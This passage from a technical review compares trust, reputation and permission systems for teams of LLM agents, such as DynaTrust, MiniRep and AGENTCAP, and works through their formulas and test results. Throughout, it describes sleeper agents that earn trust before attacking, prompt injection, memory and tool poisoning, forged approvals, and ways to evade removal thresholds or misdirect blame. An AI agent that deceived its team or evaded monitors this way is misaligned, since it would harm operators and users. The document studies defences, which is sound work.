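One response is to keep a list of sources with each message and trust the message no more than its least trusted source. If agent 2 has a trust score of 0.95 and its source has a score of 0.2, agent 1 would give the copied passage a score of 0.2. The list is hard to maintain when models rewrite and combine what they read, because the link between a sentence and its source can be lost at any step. This rule could also give a low score to everything written by an agent that reads the open web. Without source tracking, the receiver has to examine the message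 itself.

### Checking messages and merging reports

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from DynaTrust's) combines checks on messages with reputation. Its system, RAPS, treats LLM agents like devices in an ad hoc network, with no central controller. Each agent states what kinds of message it wants, and software matches new messages to interested agents.

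Each agent has a language model "watchdog" that checks every incoming message for errors and misuse of tools. Each result updates a Beta estimate of how often the sender misbehaves, and older results count for less over time. Each agent also separately rates how reliable its peers' reports are, following Buchegger and Le Boudec's design for mobile devices.

An agent may ask other agents, its witnesses, for their first-hand records of a sender. It first measures how far a witness's estimate lies from its own:

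difference between the two estimates / √(sum of their variances)

If the result is below a set tolerance, the agent multiplies the witness's counts by a number between 0 and 1 and adds them to its own. It can also accept a report that fails this test if the witness is already a trusted reporter. As printed, the formula for that exception favours witnesses whose reports have failed the test most often, presumably because of a notation error.

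The test can reject the best-supported warnings. Suppose an agent has seen eight good messages from a sender and no bad ones, so it expects misbehaviour 10 per cent of the time. One witness has seen a single bad message, and another has seen three bad and one good. Both witnesses estimate misbehaviour at 67 per cent. The test gives 2.2 for the witness with one observation and 2.8 for the witness with four, because more evidence reduces the variance. With a tolerance of 2.5, the agent would accept the weaker warning and reject the stronger one.

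Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with some agents prompted to give misleading reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the whole reputation component.

| Honest agents | Adversaries | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
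| 2 | 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

The component clearly protected the group, even when adversaries outnumbered honest agents. It is less clear that reputation was responsible, because removing the component also removed the watchdogs. The same model working alone scored 81.7 per cent on the exam, so a watchdog built on it could have spotted many wrong answers by solving the questions itself, without remembering anything about the sender.

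If that is the source of the protection, it will be weaker for work the receiver cannot easily check. The adversaries also misled the group from the start, so RAPS never had to discount a good record an agent had earned before it became adversarial.

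## Updating trust while a task is running

Li and colleagues designed DynaTrust to counter sleeper agents, which earn a good record before they attack. The RAPS experiments did not include such agents. DynaTrust checks each instruction that one agent sends another, so it can lower an agent's trust score, and eventually cut the agent off, before the team finishes its task.

### A quick check, then a jury

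A small language model called the Fast Auditor first estimates how likely each instruction is to be malicious. If the estimate is low enough, the system delivers the instruction at once. Otherwise, it sends the instruction to a jury of other agents on the team.

DynaTrust picks jurors whose roles fit the subject and whose own trust scores are high enough. Each juror reports how risky the instruction looks and how confident it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, then calculates

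risk = (total weight of "harmful" votes) / (total weight of all votes)

Suppose a juror with a trust score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 votes "harmful". Two others vote "harmless", one with a trust score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5, the other with 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying trust by confidence gives weights of 0.81, 0.40 and 0.24, so the risk is 0.81/1.45, or 0.56. A simple majority vote would have let the instruction through.

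The 0.85 cut-off discards doubts that the jurors share. If all three put the risk at 0.8, none of them votes "harmful" and the combined risk is zero. A sleeper could exploit this by spreading an attack over several steps that each look ambiguous, which is how Li and colleagues expect sleepers to behave. The jurors also report their own confidence, so a compromised juror can always claim to be certain.

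A juror's trust score depends on whether its own instructions were safe, not on whether its earlier verdicts were right. EigenTrust similarly assumes that peers that supply good files will rate others reliably. A sleeper that has not yet attacked has a high score, so it can sit on juries and its vote carries full weight.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most jurors are honest, and that a coordinated group could defeat it by dominating one area of expertise. Since the jurors come from the relevant area, two compromised programmers on a jury of three might be enough to defeat it, no matter how many honest planners and testers the team has.

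### The update and the tests

After each verdict, DynaTrust updates the sender's Beta trust score, applying a failure penalty for unsafe instructions. Good and bad outcomes both count for more when the task is critical, which makes it harder for an agent to offset harmful code with good behaviour on trivial jobs. When the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and replaces it with a fresh copy.

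Every agent starts with a trust score of 1, whereas a newcomer to EigenTrust starts with zero. Full initial trust is reasonable in a closed team whose owner chose every member. In an open market, it would let attackers regain full trust by returning under new names.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams built with four software frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each running on five language models. The teams worked on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. One item in six was instead a harmful request from the AdvBench collection. These requests triggered sleepers among the programming agents. The table shows averages across all frameworks and models.

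| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

The first column leaves out the roughly 7 per cent of attacks that the models refused by themselves.

Isolating agents after a single failed check blocked slightly more attacks, but the teams completed far fewer tasks. Language models sometimes produce suspicious output even without an attacker, so this rule soon removes honest agents. The comparison is good evidence for waiting for the results of several checks before acting against an agent.

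Like Dubey's monitor, DynaTrust would raise far more false alarms than real ones if attacks were rare. With one attack in every 1,000 items, its rates would produce about 24 false alarms for each attack blocked.

DynaTrust also did much better than AgentShield, an auditing system without trust scores, which blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be a later version of AgentShield. This version audits the 30 per cent of agents with the most central positions in the team. Three small models check each message from these agents, and if any of them flags it, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote.

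In Wang and colleagues' own tests, which mostly used question-answering tasks, one malicious agent among six workers cut accuracy by an average of 21.4 points. MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of those points, which they report as a recovery rate of 92.5 per cent. This rate measures regained accuracy, not blocked attacks, so it does not contradict the 48.7 per cent figure. But it does suggest that AgentShield's poor result was partly due to the task, and that DynaTrust's lead might be smaller on other tasks.

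### How much the trust score contributed

Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust with some of its parts removed. These are the averages over the same 20 combinations of framework and model:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Auditor only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except the trust update | 80% | 7% |
| Full system | 92% | 2% |

Without the trust update, the system blocked between 75 and 88 per cent of attacks, depending on the combination, so most of the protection came from auditing. Adding the trust update cut the share of attacks that got through from 20 to 8 per cent and removed almost two-thirds of the false alarms.

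The jump from 41 to 80 per cent is hard to explain. As Li and colleagues describe it, the auditor either delivers an instruction or refers it to the jury. Putting the auditor in front of the jury should save time but not make the jury block nearly twice as many attacks. Either the combined version contained something else that stopped attacks, or the two parts interact in a way they don't describe.

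### Sixty-two turns on the team

In a longer case study, Li and colleagues followed one programming agent through a 100-turn workload that included 20 attacks. The agent's score dropped sharply after an attack at turn 7, partly recovered, and dropped again at turn 34. It fell below the threshold only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The replacement agent's score was about 0.95 within three turns.

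The sleeper thus stayed on the team for 62 turns after its first recorded attack. The audit had detected it by turn 7, when its score fell because the audit had judged an instruction unsafe. Keeping an agent does limited damage while the audit catches its attacks. But if the audit misses one attack in five, as it did on average without the trust update, an agent that attacks another 15 times will probably succeed about three times.

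Li and colleagues describe the failure penalty only as much greater than 1, but the case study allows a rough estimate. One of the 20 attacks came at turn 89, so there were at most 19 by turn 69. If every turn counted equally, 50 good outcomes and 19 bad ones produce a score of 0.226 when the penalty is 9:

50 / (50 + 9 × 19) = 0.226

With fewer attacks before turn 69, the penalty would have to be larger.

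The published update has no forgetting factor, so even a penalty of 9 has little effect on an agent with a long good record. An agent with 100 good outcomes would fall below 0.3 on its 26th consecutive failure, and one with 1,000 good outcomes on its 260th. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, either agent would fall below 0.3 after three failures. Li and colleagues write that a single malicious act can make trust collapse, but an agent with 100 good outcomes would fall below 0.3 after one failure only if the penalty were above 233.

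*DART* (2026), which describes a blockchain-based reputation system for teams of LLM agents, also found that attackers last longer if they keep doing some honest work. Its three malicious agents built up trust before attacking. The first agent's reputation fell from 0.50 at round 30 to 0.057 at round 32, and the system removed the agent. The other two still did some honest work and lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The team's success rate fell to 87.6 per cent during the attacks and recovered to 99.8 per cent afterwards.

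DynaTrust is not mathematically a form of EigenTrust, although its paper cites EigenTrust for its dynamic trust model. The links in its "dynamic trust graph" record which agents may communicate, not which agents trust each other. Each agent has one score, which the system calculates from audit verdicts. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* accordingly groups DynaTrust with Beta models. Agents in DynaTrust do not pass trust to one another, whereas agents in RAPS merge their peers' evidence with their own. A compromised agent in DynaTrust therefore cannot raise an accomplice's score by rating it highly, although it can help the accomplice by voting on a jury.

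### Judging messages from a model's attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate language model outside the team reads every message. The system checks the messages by examining what happens inside that model, rather than relying on the model's stated judgment.

The method uses attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier piece of text influences what a language model is processing now. Components called attention heads do this in parallel. He and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For each message, they averaged the attention weights across layers to get 32 numbers, one for each head position.

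He and colleagues then built a collection of more than 20,000 messages, most of which were faulty in exactly one way: factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. Faulty messages generally drew more attention than sound ones, and different faults activated different attention heads. They trained six simple statistical models (logistic regressions) on these patterns, each of which estimates the probability that a message has a particular fault.

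The patterns distinguished good messages from bad ones better than GPT-4o's ratings did, and checking a message took 0.41 seconds instead of 11.71. They were weakest at detecting factual errors. At the threshold He and colleagues chose, the factual test wrongly flagged a third of the messages without factual errors. The system therefore sends uncertain cases to another model that can search the web.

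The system assesses trust in both messages and agents. It filters out any message that exceeds the threshold for one of the six faults, whoever sent it. It also keeps a dated record of each sender's violations and removes an agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries were violations.

In one experiment, four agents that could all talk to each other answered physics questions. An attacker intercepted and rewrote their messages to make the team refuse to answer. This worked 94.6 per cent of the time without protection, 23.5 per cent with message filtering, and 1.4 per cent when the system could also remove agents. In all the main tests, the removal rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones.

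The benefits were smaller against attacks that tried to make the team answer wrongly. One attack inserted errors into an agent's messages and raised the team's error rate from 39.6 to 74.5 per cent. Filtering lowered it to 49.1 per cent, and removing the agent did little better, at 48.8 per cent. The system's own mistakes also raised the error rate to 42.6 per cent when there was no attack.

When He and colleagues compromised three of the four agents instead of one, the system still caught 77.6 per cent of the rewritten messages, down from 85.4 per cent. The attack succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.2 per cent without protection. DynaTrust's jury would probably fail against a malicious majority like this, because its jurors come from the team. The agents cannot outvote an outside checker, but the whole defence then depends on it.

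None of these attackers built up trust first. He and colleagues discuss that case but do not test it, arguing that the filter would stop the malicious messages and the records would expose even a short burst of attacks. The claim about the filter is sound, since a good record does not help a message pass it. The claim about the records does not fit the removal rule. If an agent sends one message per query, a burst of ten attacks makes up only half of its last 20 messages, well short of the 80 per cent needed for removal. An agent that attacked in every other message could stay on the team indefinitely, and any attack that got past the filter would still do damage.

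### MiniRep: checking answers before counting votes

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published MiniRep, a method for counting votes in a debate between LLM agents. In the earlier example about the centre of a circle, three attackers with high reputations outvoted seven honest agents. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by judging each answer before counting it.

MiniRep gives each answer a quality score, based on its agreement with the other answers and on the opinion of a small language model trained to recognise correct ones. It also gives the answer a risk score for signs of manipulation, such as text that falsely claims the other agents already agree. The agent's voting weight then becomes

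historical weight × exp[3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk]

with further reductions for agents that MiniRep has recently flagged. In the example, suppose that each attacker has a historical weight of 3 and each honest agent has a weight of 1, so the attackers would win by 9 to 7. If the attackers' answers score 0.3 below the median for quality, and the honest answers are at the median, each attacker's weight falls to 3 × *e*^−0.9, or about 1.22. The honest agents now win by 7 to 3.7, even if no answer shows signs of manipulation. The attackers lose influence in the same task in which they turn.

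MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Three such agents with equal weights count as 1.11 agents. After the vote, MiniRep updates each agent's history. Its measure of recent quality falls almost four times as fast as it rises, and a flagged agent has less weight for the next three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three collections: competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and identifying emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). They used 112 attack conditions for each collection, combining seven kinds of attack, four mixtures of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents were malicious. In two kinds of attack, the malicious agents answered honestly for 30 tasks to build reputation before attacking.

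The competing methods included a plain vote, EigenTrust and Beta scores. After each task, every reputation method received the same feedback from the small language model, but only MiniRep could use that model's assessment before the vote. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Plain vote | EigenTrust | Beta | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no attack | 59.25 | 56.00 | 55.25 | 66.75 |
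| MATH, under attack | 43.75 | 42.01 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming, no attack | 79.50 | 76.50 | 76.75 | 77.75 |
| Programming, under attack | 51.75 | 77.92 | 73.87 | 78.15 |

On MATH, MiniRep solved 61.95 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 54.37 per cent for Beta, the best of the other methods. But MiniRep's lead over its best competitor was similar without attacks, and the attacks lowered its score by 4.80 points and Beta's by only 0.88. MiniRep's advantage on MATH therefore seems to come mainly from picking better answers rather than from resisting attacks.

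On programming, MiniRep beat EigenTrust by only 0.23 points under attack. On GoEmotions under attack, MiniRep had the most exactly correct answers, but Beta did better when partly correct answers earned credit.

The detectors identified few attackers. On MATH, MiniRep flagged about 35 per cent of the malicious answers and 9 per cent of the others. On programming, it flagged about 9 per cent of the malicious answers in the main group of attacks. MiniRep can still do well without flagging a malicious answer, as long as it gives that answer a lower quality score than the correct ones.

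Zhang and colleagues disabled debate between the agents. Every voting method used the same stored answers, and no agent saw another agent's answer before the vote. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it also means a compromised agent could not persuade or infect the others. The results therefore concern how to count votes after some agents have been compromised, and do not address how to stop the harm from spreading through their messages.

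### Why EigenTrust did well on code

Zhang and colleagues report results for eight programming conditions in which agents first built reputation and then attacked. MiniRep beat the best competitor in five, tied in two and lost in one. It won by one to three tasks out of 100, and EigenTrust was the best competitor in five of the eight conditions. When three agents running on the strongest models attacked together on each of the last 70 tasks, the plain vote solved 45 tasks, EigenTrust 78 and MiniRep 81.

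EigenTrust succeeded in this test even though its scores fall slowly after an agent turns. Each reputation method chose seven of the ten agents to vote, and all ten had records of the same length. An attacker therefore lost its vote as soon as it ranked in the bottom three, however little its score had fallen. In the earlier three-agent example, a single failure lowered agent 3's score only from 0.286 to 0.284, but that was enough to put it last. A small fall would matter much less in a marketplace where a compromised veteran competes with newer agents that have shorter records.

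The test also left out the central part of EigenTrust. The agents did not rate each other, so Zhang and colleagues used the small model's feedback as every agent's ratings. All the rows in the table of shares were therefore the same list, *c*. Whatever scores the calculation starts with, one round turns them into

*t* = 0.85 *c* + 0.15/10

and another round changes nothing. No trust passes along chains of ratings. The grant is also spread evenly over all ten agents, so there are no pre-trusted peers. The good results on programming thus support keeping a running count of outcomes, but they are not evidence about propagation.

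EigenTrust did slightly worse than a plain vote on MATH, probably because the feedback was too harsh. In the main group of attacks, the small model gave low marks to 45 per cent of non-attack answers on MATH, compared with only 6 per cent on programming. EigenTrust replaces negative sums with zero, so harsh feedback can leave it with little or nothing to rank agents by.

The figures on which agents voted fit this explanation. With EigenTrust, at least one malicious answer entered the vote on 94.8 per cent of attacked MATH tasks, almost the same as when seven agents were chosen at random (95.2 per cent). On attacked programming tasks, the figure was only 51.3 per cent. Beta scores have no cut-off at zero and could still rank the agents on MATH, where a malicious answer entered the vote on 31.2 per cent of attacked tasks.

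### The problem of evidence

Zhang and colleagues argue that classical reputation systems fail in debates mainly because they lack reliable feedback on each agent. A peer that downloads a file can see whether it is genuine and who supplied it, but a client that receives a group's final answer may not know whether the answer is right or which agents were responsible for it. Attackers can also make a wrong answer look reasonable, for example by faking a consensus, and the client may then record it as a success.

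The comparison between MATH and programming supports this view, since the same EigenTrust formula did badly with one set of feedback and well with the other. But the experiments do not measure how much MiniRep's better use of feedback contributes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring it would require running MiniRep with the learned feedback removed, which they did not do.

Their claim that nobody can observe each agent's contribution is also too strong for the debates they tested. Each of the ten agents submitted its own answer, and MiniRep had access to all of them but no reliable way to tell which were right. Programming tasks often come with examples that a program can be run against, so evidence of correctness is easier to get there than in an open-ended discussion.

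When no such test exists, a language model can act as the judge. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system in which a judge estimates how much each agent contributed to the group's answer. The system can withstand a majority of adversaries, but a weak judge makes the scores noisy and the answers less accurate. The system relies on the judge much as EigenTrust relies on its pre-trusted peers, so an attacker that can fool the judge can corrupt every agent's score.

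Assigning blame is even harder when agents divide the work, as they do in the programming teams that DynaTrust protects. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, defines the failure step as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails, and attributes the failure to the agent that acted at that step.

This definition can blame the wrong agent when there is an attacker. Suppose a compromised agent plants a subtle bug that a careful reviewer could still catch. The task can still succeed, so this is not yet the failure step. If the honest reviewer misses the bug and its approval releases the code, failure becomes inevitable at the reviewer's step, so the reviewer takes the blame and the attacker keeps its good record.

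Even without such tricks, language models often misidentify the agent responsible for a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that direct screening by a language model identified the responsible agent in 53.45 per cent of a set of hand-crafted cases and the exact step in only 18.97 per cent.

A reputation system can tolerate that much error if the mistakes are spread evenly across the honest agents. Suppose one compromised agent ruins half the jobs of a four-agent team, and the system blames the right agent for 53.45 per cent of those failures. The compromised agent is then blamed in about 27 per cent of all jobs and each honest agent in about 8 per cent. With a failure penalty of 9, the compromised agent's Beta trust score settles at about 0.23 and the others' at about 0.57, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove only the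 compromised agent.

The result changes if the attacker can direct all the misplaced blame at one colleague. That colleague would then get the blame in about 23 per cent of all jobs, and its score would settle at about 0.27. The system would isolate this honest agent along with the attacker.

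## Acting on a fallen score

A low score prevents harm only if it changes what the agent can do. A team can give the agent's answers less weight, cut the agent off, replace it with a clean copy or withdraw some of its permissions. These responses differ in how much harm they stop and how much is lost if the agent turns out to be honest.

### Less weight or isolation

Lowering an agent's weight suits decisions that several agents make together. MiniRep does this when it counts votes, and EigenTrust does it when a peer picks download partners in proportion to their scores. The response takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do alone. For example, an agent whose weight has been halved can still send a payment in full.

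Isolation stops all the agent's messages but also loses its work. It can also come too late for partners the agent has already misled. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "infected" for these partners, honest agents that now repeat the attacker's claims. In one experiment, attackers had only one round to spread false information. When the defence dealt with the attackers but not the infected agents, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 11 per cent more often after three rounds than when it dealt with both, and attacks through malicious tools succeeded 30 per cent more often.

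INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a duplicate of the least suspicious agent and uses a language model to remove malicious content from the infected agents' replies. In teams running on GPT-4o mini, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds fell from 67.5 to 2.1 per cent under tool attacks and from 38.3 to 6.1 per cent under memory attacks. The duplicate keeps the original's role, memory and tools. This is fine if the team's members are interchangeable, but a programming team that lost its only tester might end up with two planners and no tester.

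### Replacing an agent with a clean copy

DynaTrust's copy keeps the role and skill description of the agent it replaces, but discards that agent's memory, which Li and colleagues assume is corrupted. They reconnect the copy to the same neighbours so that work can continue.

The copy starts with a trust score of 1, like every other agent in DynaTrust. If the corrupted memory caused the old agent's failures, those failures are little evidence of how a copy without that memory will behave. A copy that inherited a score below 0.3 would also face isolation before it had done any work. The high starting score can fall quickly because little evidence supports it. With the failure penalty of about 9 estimated earlier, and counts that start near zero, a copy with three good outcomes would drop to 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25 after one failure.

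Replacing an agent with a fresh copy fails if the cause of the compromise lies outside the agent's memory. The copy may read the same poisoned web page, call the same malicious tool or receive the same instruction from an infected neighbour. If somebody trained a trigger into the model, a copy running on that model has it too. If an attacker stole the agent's keys, the copy needs new ones.

Engineers who protect industrial control systems face a similar problem. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) warns that an attacker may compromise a refreshed replica through the same vulnerability, and discusses running replicas on different operating systems. The equivalent for an LLM agent would be to run a copy on a different model, although the same text may well compromise both models.

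A better remedy is to find and repair the source of the harm. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces suspicious content back through the team's exchanges and determines whether each harmful step came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. It then repairs the earliest harmful steps, for example by cleaning a memory or calling a tool again, and replays the later steps that depended on them. In teams arranged as a chain, it cut the success rate of tool attacks from 44.0 to 6.3 per cent and of memory attacks from 29.3 to 6.7 per cent. Replaying the steps can correct the team's answer but cannot undo an email already sent or a payment already made.

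Repairing an agent's memory is harder than wiping it. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful memories in agents and then asked the agents to clean up, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The agents removed the harmful memory in 86.3 per cent of poisoned cases, but they kept all the harmless memories they needed in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent. Wiping everything is therefore safer when the agent can rebuild what it needs from other records, but it destroys a lot of useful memory when the agent has spent months learning a client's preferences.

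*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a way to keep a compromised agent in place. Its system, AcMAS, shifts the agent's activations, the numbers its model computes while processing text, towards the pattern typical of normal agents. The correction is stronger the further the agent has strayed from that pattern. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

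### Trust-Gated Capability Control

Withdrawing permissions leaves the agent on the team but limits the damage it can do. *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, from October 2026, makes each permission depend on five aspects of trust, ordered from the most basic upwards:

- epistemic: whether the agent's claims are accurate and its confidence justified
- behavioural: whether it cooperates as expected
- role: whether it keeps to its own job
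- social: whether it is accountable to the other agents
- institutional: whether it follows the rules of the wider system

Each aspect has its own Beta score with a forgetting factor and a failure penalty, and the system updates the score after checking that aspect.

A failure in a basic aspect also lowers the aspects above it. If *T*ⱼ is the score for aspect *j*, its effective score is

*E*ⱼ = *T*ⱼ × Πₖ [1 − *C*ⱼₖ (1 − *T*ₖ)]

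The product runs over every aspect *k* more basic than *j*, and *C*ⱼₖ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly *j* depends on *k*. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for behaviour but 0.2 for epistemic reliability, and the dependence is 0.8. Its effective score for behaviour is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.2)), or about 0.32.

The system then combines the five effective scores into one:

Φ = (Σⱼ *α*ⱼ *E*ⱼᵖ)^(1/*p*)

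The weights *α*ⱼ add up to 1 and shift towards the aspects that have recently caused the most harm. The exponent *p* is negative, which keeps Φ close to the lowest score. If the weights are equal, four effective scores are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.2, an ordinary average gives 0.76, while Φ with *p* at −6 is 0.26.

An agent holds a permission only while Φ meets that permission's threshold and each required aspect meets its own minimum. The system checks this at every step, so an agent loses the permission when its scores fall too low and regains it when they recover.

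The main theorem concerns an agent that behaves agreeably while its epistemic score collapses to some low value δ. The agent loses every permission whose threshold is above *κ*δ, however high its behavioural score, where *κ* is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/*p*. With five equal weights and *p* at −6, *κ* is 1.31. An epistemic score of 0.2 would therefore remove every permission with a threshold above 0.26, whereas a system that used only the behavioural score would withdraw nothing. The proof relies on the fact that Φ cannot rise far above the lowest score it combines. The theorem guarantees that the agent loses these permissions once its score has fallen, but not that a compromised agent's score will fall.

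In the simulation, one agent passed about 90 per cent of its checks on every aspect until step 80. Its epistemic reliability then dropped to 0.3, while its behavioural reliability stayed at 0.93. Over 400 runs with a threshold of 0.55, the system withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average, with a median of two.

That speed suggests the threshold was close to an honest agent's normal level. With the simulation's forgetting factor of 0.985 and failure penalty of 3, an agent with a reliability of 0.9 scores about 0.75. Two failed epistemic checks in a row lower that only to about 0.68. Unless other scores or the weights also change, this reduces Φ by at most a tenth, so Φ could not have been much above 0.61 before the turn. An agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks fails at least one of the five in 41 per cent of steps. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* does not report how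 often honest agents lost the permission.

The design assumes that every aspect has an informative check, that the designer knows how the aspects depend on each other, and that the operator sets sensible thresholds. Informative checks are the hardest to provide. The simulation replaced them with random draws at fixed success rates and involved no language model. It also assumed that a compromised agent starts to fail most of its epistemic checks. An attacker could instead keep the agent accurate and misuse one permission, much as the postmark-mcp package kept delivering email correctly while copying it to an outsider.

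### Limits that do not depend on trust

An operator can instead limit what an agent may do, regardless of its score. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested such limits in September 2026 on a team of four agents. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, a Validator reviewed it, and an Executor carried it out on a database of emails.

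The Executor acted only if the request had a signed approval, valid for one task and one use, and a separate program found the action on a list of permitted actions and resources. The list did not depend on the Validator's opinion or any agent's record.

Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. In one set of trials, they replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that approved everything. The authorisation rules stopped every unsafe action, all of which went ahead without them. Because the researchers had built the Validator to fail, the result measures the effect of the rules, not how easily a language model is deceived.

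When the attacker held the signing key, the list of permitted actions alone stopped every unsafe action, while requiring a signature alone stopped none. A signature shows who approved an action but doesn't show whether the action is permitted.

In other trials, the Validator was a real language model that received a forged approval in a retrieved document. It never approved an unsafe task, but the forgeries led it to block 49 per cent of legitimate ones. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, which removed forged approvals before they reached the Validator, and that figure fell to 7.4 per cent. The Validator then approved 4.2 per cent of unsafe tasks, but the authorisation rules blocked all of them.

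The study used one model, and the same group wrote both the tasks and the list, which agreed with the correct answer on all 60 tasks. Few real operators could write a list that accurate. A list of permitted actions and resources also cannot stop an agent from using them to do harm. An agent allowed to email customers can send them false information, and one allowed to edit code can add a bug.

Finer rules narrow this gap. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that also checks where important details come from. It blocks a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but allows it if the user supplied the name. On AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with planted malicious instructions, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 33.2 per cent to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 45.6 to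 5.1 per cent for GPT-4o. It also lowered the agents' task completion rates in the absence of attacks, by 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to make the agent write something misleading, which no rule about tools can prevent.

Fixed limits need no detection, so they can block even the first harmful act by an agent with a perfect record. But useful agents need broad powers, and nobody can list every harmful use of those powers in advance. Trust-based permissions address this by narrowing an agent's powers for a time when there is evidence that it has changed. The choice depends largely on whether someone can say beforehand which actions are unacceptable, which is easier for deleting a database than for giving bad advice.

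Operators can combine fixed rules with a trust score. AGENTCAP applies fixed rules to every request and keeps a trust score that can withdraw permissions. Its published comparison is between having the whole system on and having it off, so it does not show how much the score adds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents with good reputations standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo, while adapting permissions in areas such as healthcare to the risk of each task. If reputation can only narrow a fixed set of permissions, an attacker who takes over a highly rated agent gains no permissions beyond that set.

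### Choosing partners and deciding whom to inspect

A reputation can help a client choose between two agents that are both allowed to do the job, which fixed limits cannot. It can also show where checking is most worthwhile. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this in a game where four agents had to combine their answers to escape. Checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin, and submitting a wrong answer killed the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted an answer, the game eliminated an agent at random.

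Chen compared six models with versions of themselves that had no memory of past games. When one scripted teammate was always right, four of the models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4. After the scripted teammate made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7 per cent without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread their extra checks over the whole team.

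Checking everyone all the time did not make agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks for a reliable partner and had the lowest score in every condition. Almost all its deaths came from failing to submit an answer. The result depends on the game's penalty for delay, so a client with plenty of time could be more cautious.

Inspecting a trusted agent less often delays detection if that agent is compromised. Suppose a client inspects half of an agent's jobs at random and an inspection always reveals harm. On average, the client catches a compromised agent on the second bad job. If a good record leads the client to cut inspections by 85 per cent, it catches the agent on about the thirteenth. The client can limit this delay and keep most of the reduction in inspections by setting a minimum inspection rate that applies however good an agent's reputation is, and by inspecting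 every job that could do serious damage.

### False alarms and the way back

The right response to a fallen score depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is compromised, *H* the harm that a response would prevent, and *W* its cost if the agent is honest. The response is worthwhile on average if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *W*

In the earlier example of rare attacks, only about one alarm in 300 was real. Isolating an agent after such an alarm makes sense only if isolating a compromised agent prevents at least about 300 times as much harm as isolating an honest one causes. Asking a person to confirm the agent's next large payment disrupts an honest agent far less, so weaker evidence can justify it.

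Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) describes a system that automatically restores computers that appear compromised, and acknowledges that a flood of false alerts could trigger needless recoveries. AGENTCAP has a similar weakness, because a refused request lowers the agent's trust even if the rules prevented any harm. If planted text makes an honest agent attempt three forbidden actions, the agent can end up in a sandbox, where it has no permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe any way for an agent to leave the sandbox.

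Their trust score falls by 30 per cent after each anomaly and recovers 1 per cent of its distance from 1 after each normal outcome. It starts at 0.8, and their example policy for a bank requires at least 0.8 to send money. One refused request lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, so the agent cannot make payments again until it has had 79 normal outcomes. An honest agent with one anomaly in every 20 outcomes, evenly spaced, would eventually score below 0.3 and enter the sandbox. Slow recovery penalises an attacker who alternates between good and bad behaviour, but it penalises an agent that makes honest mistakes just as much.

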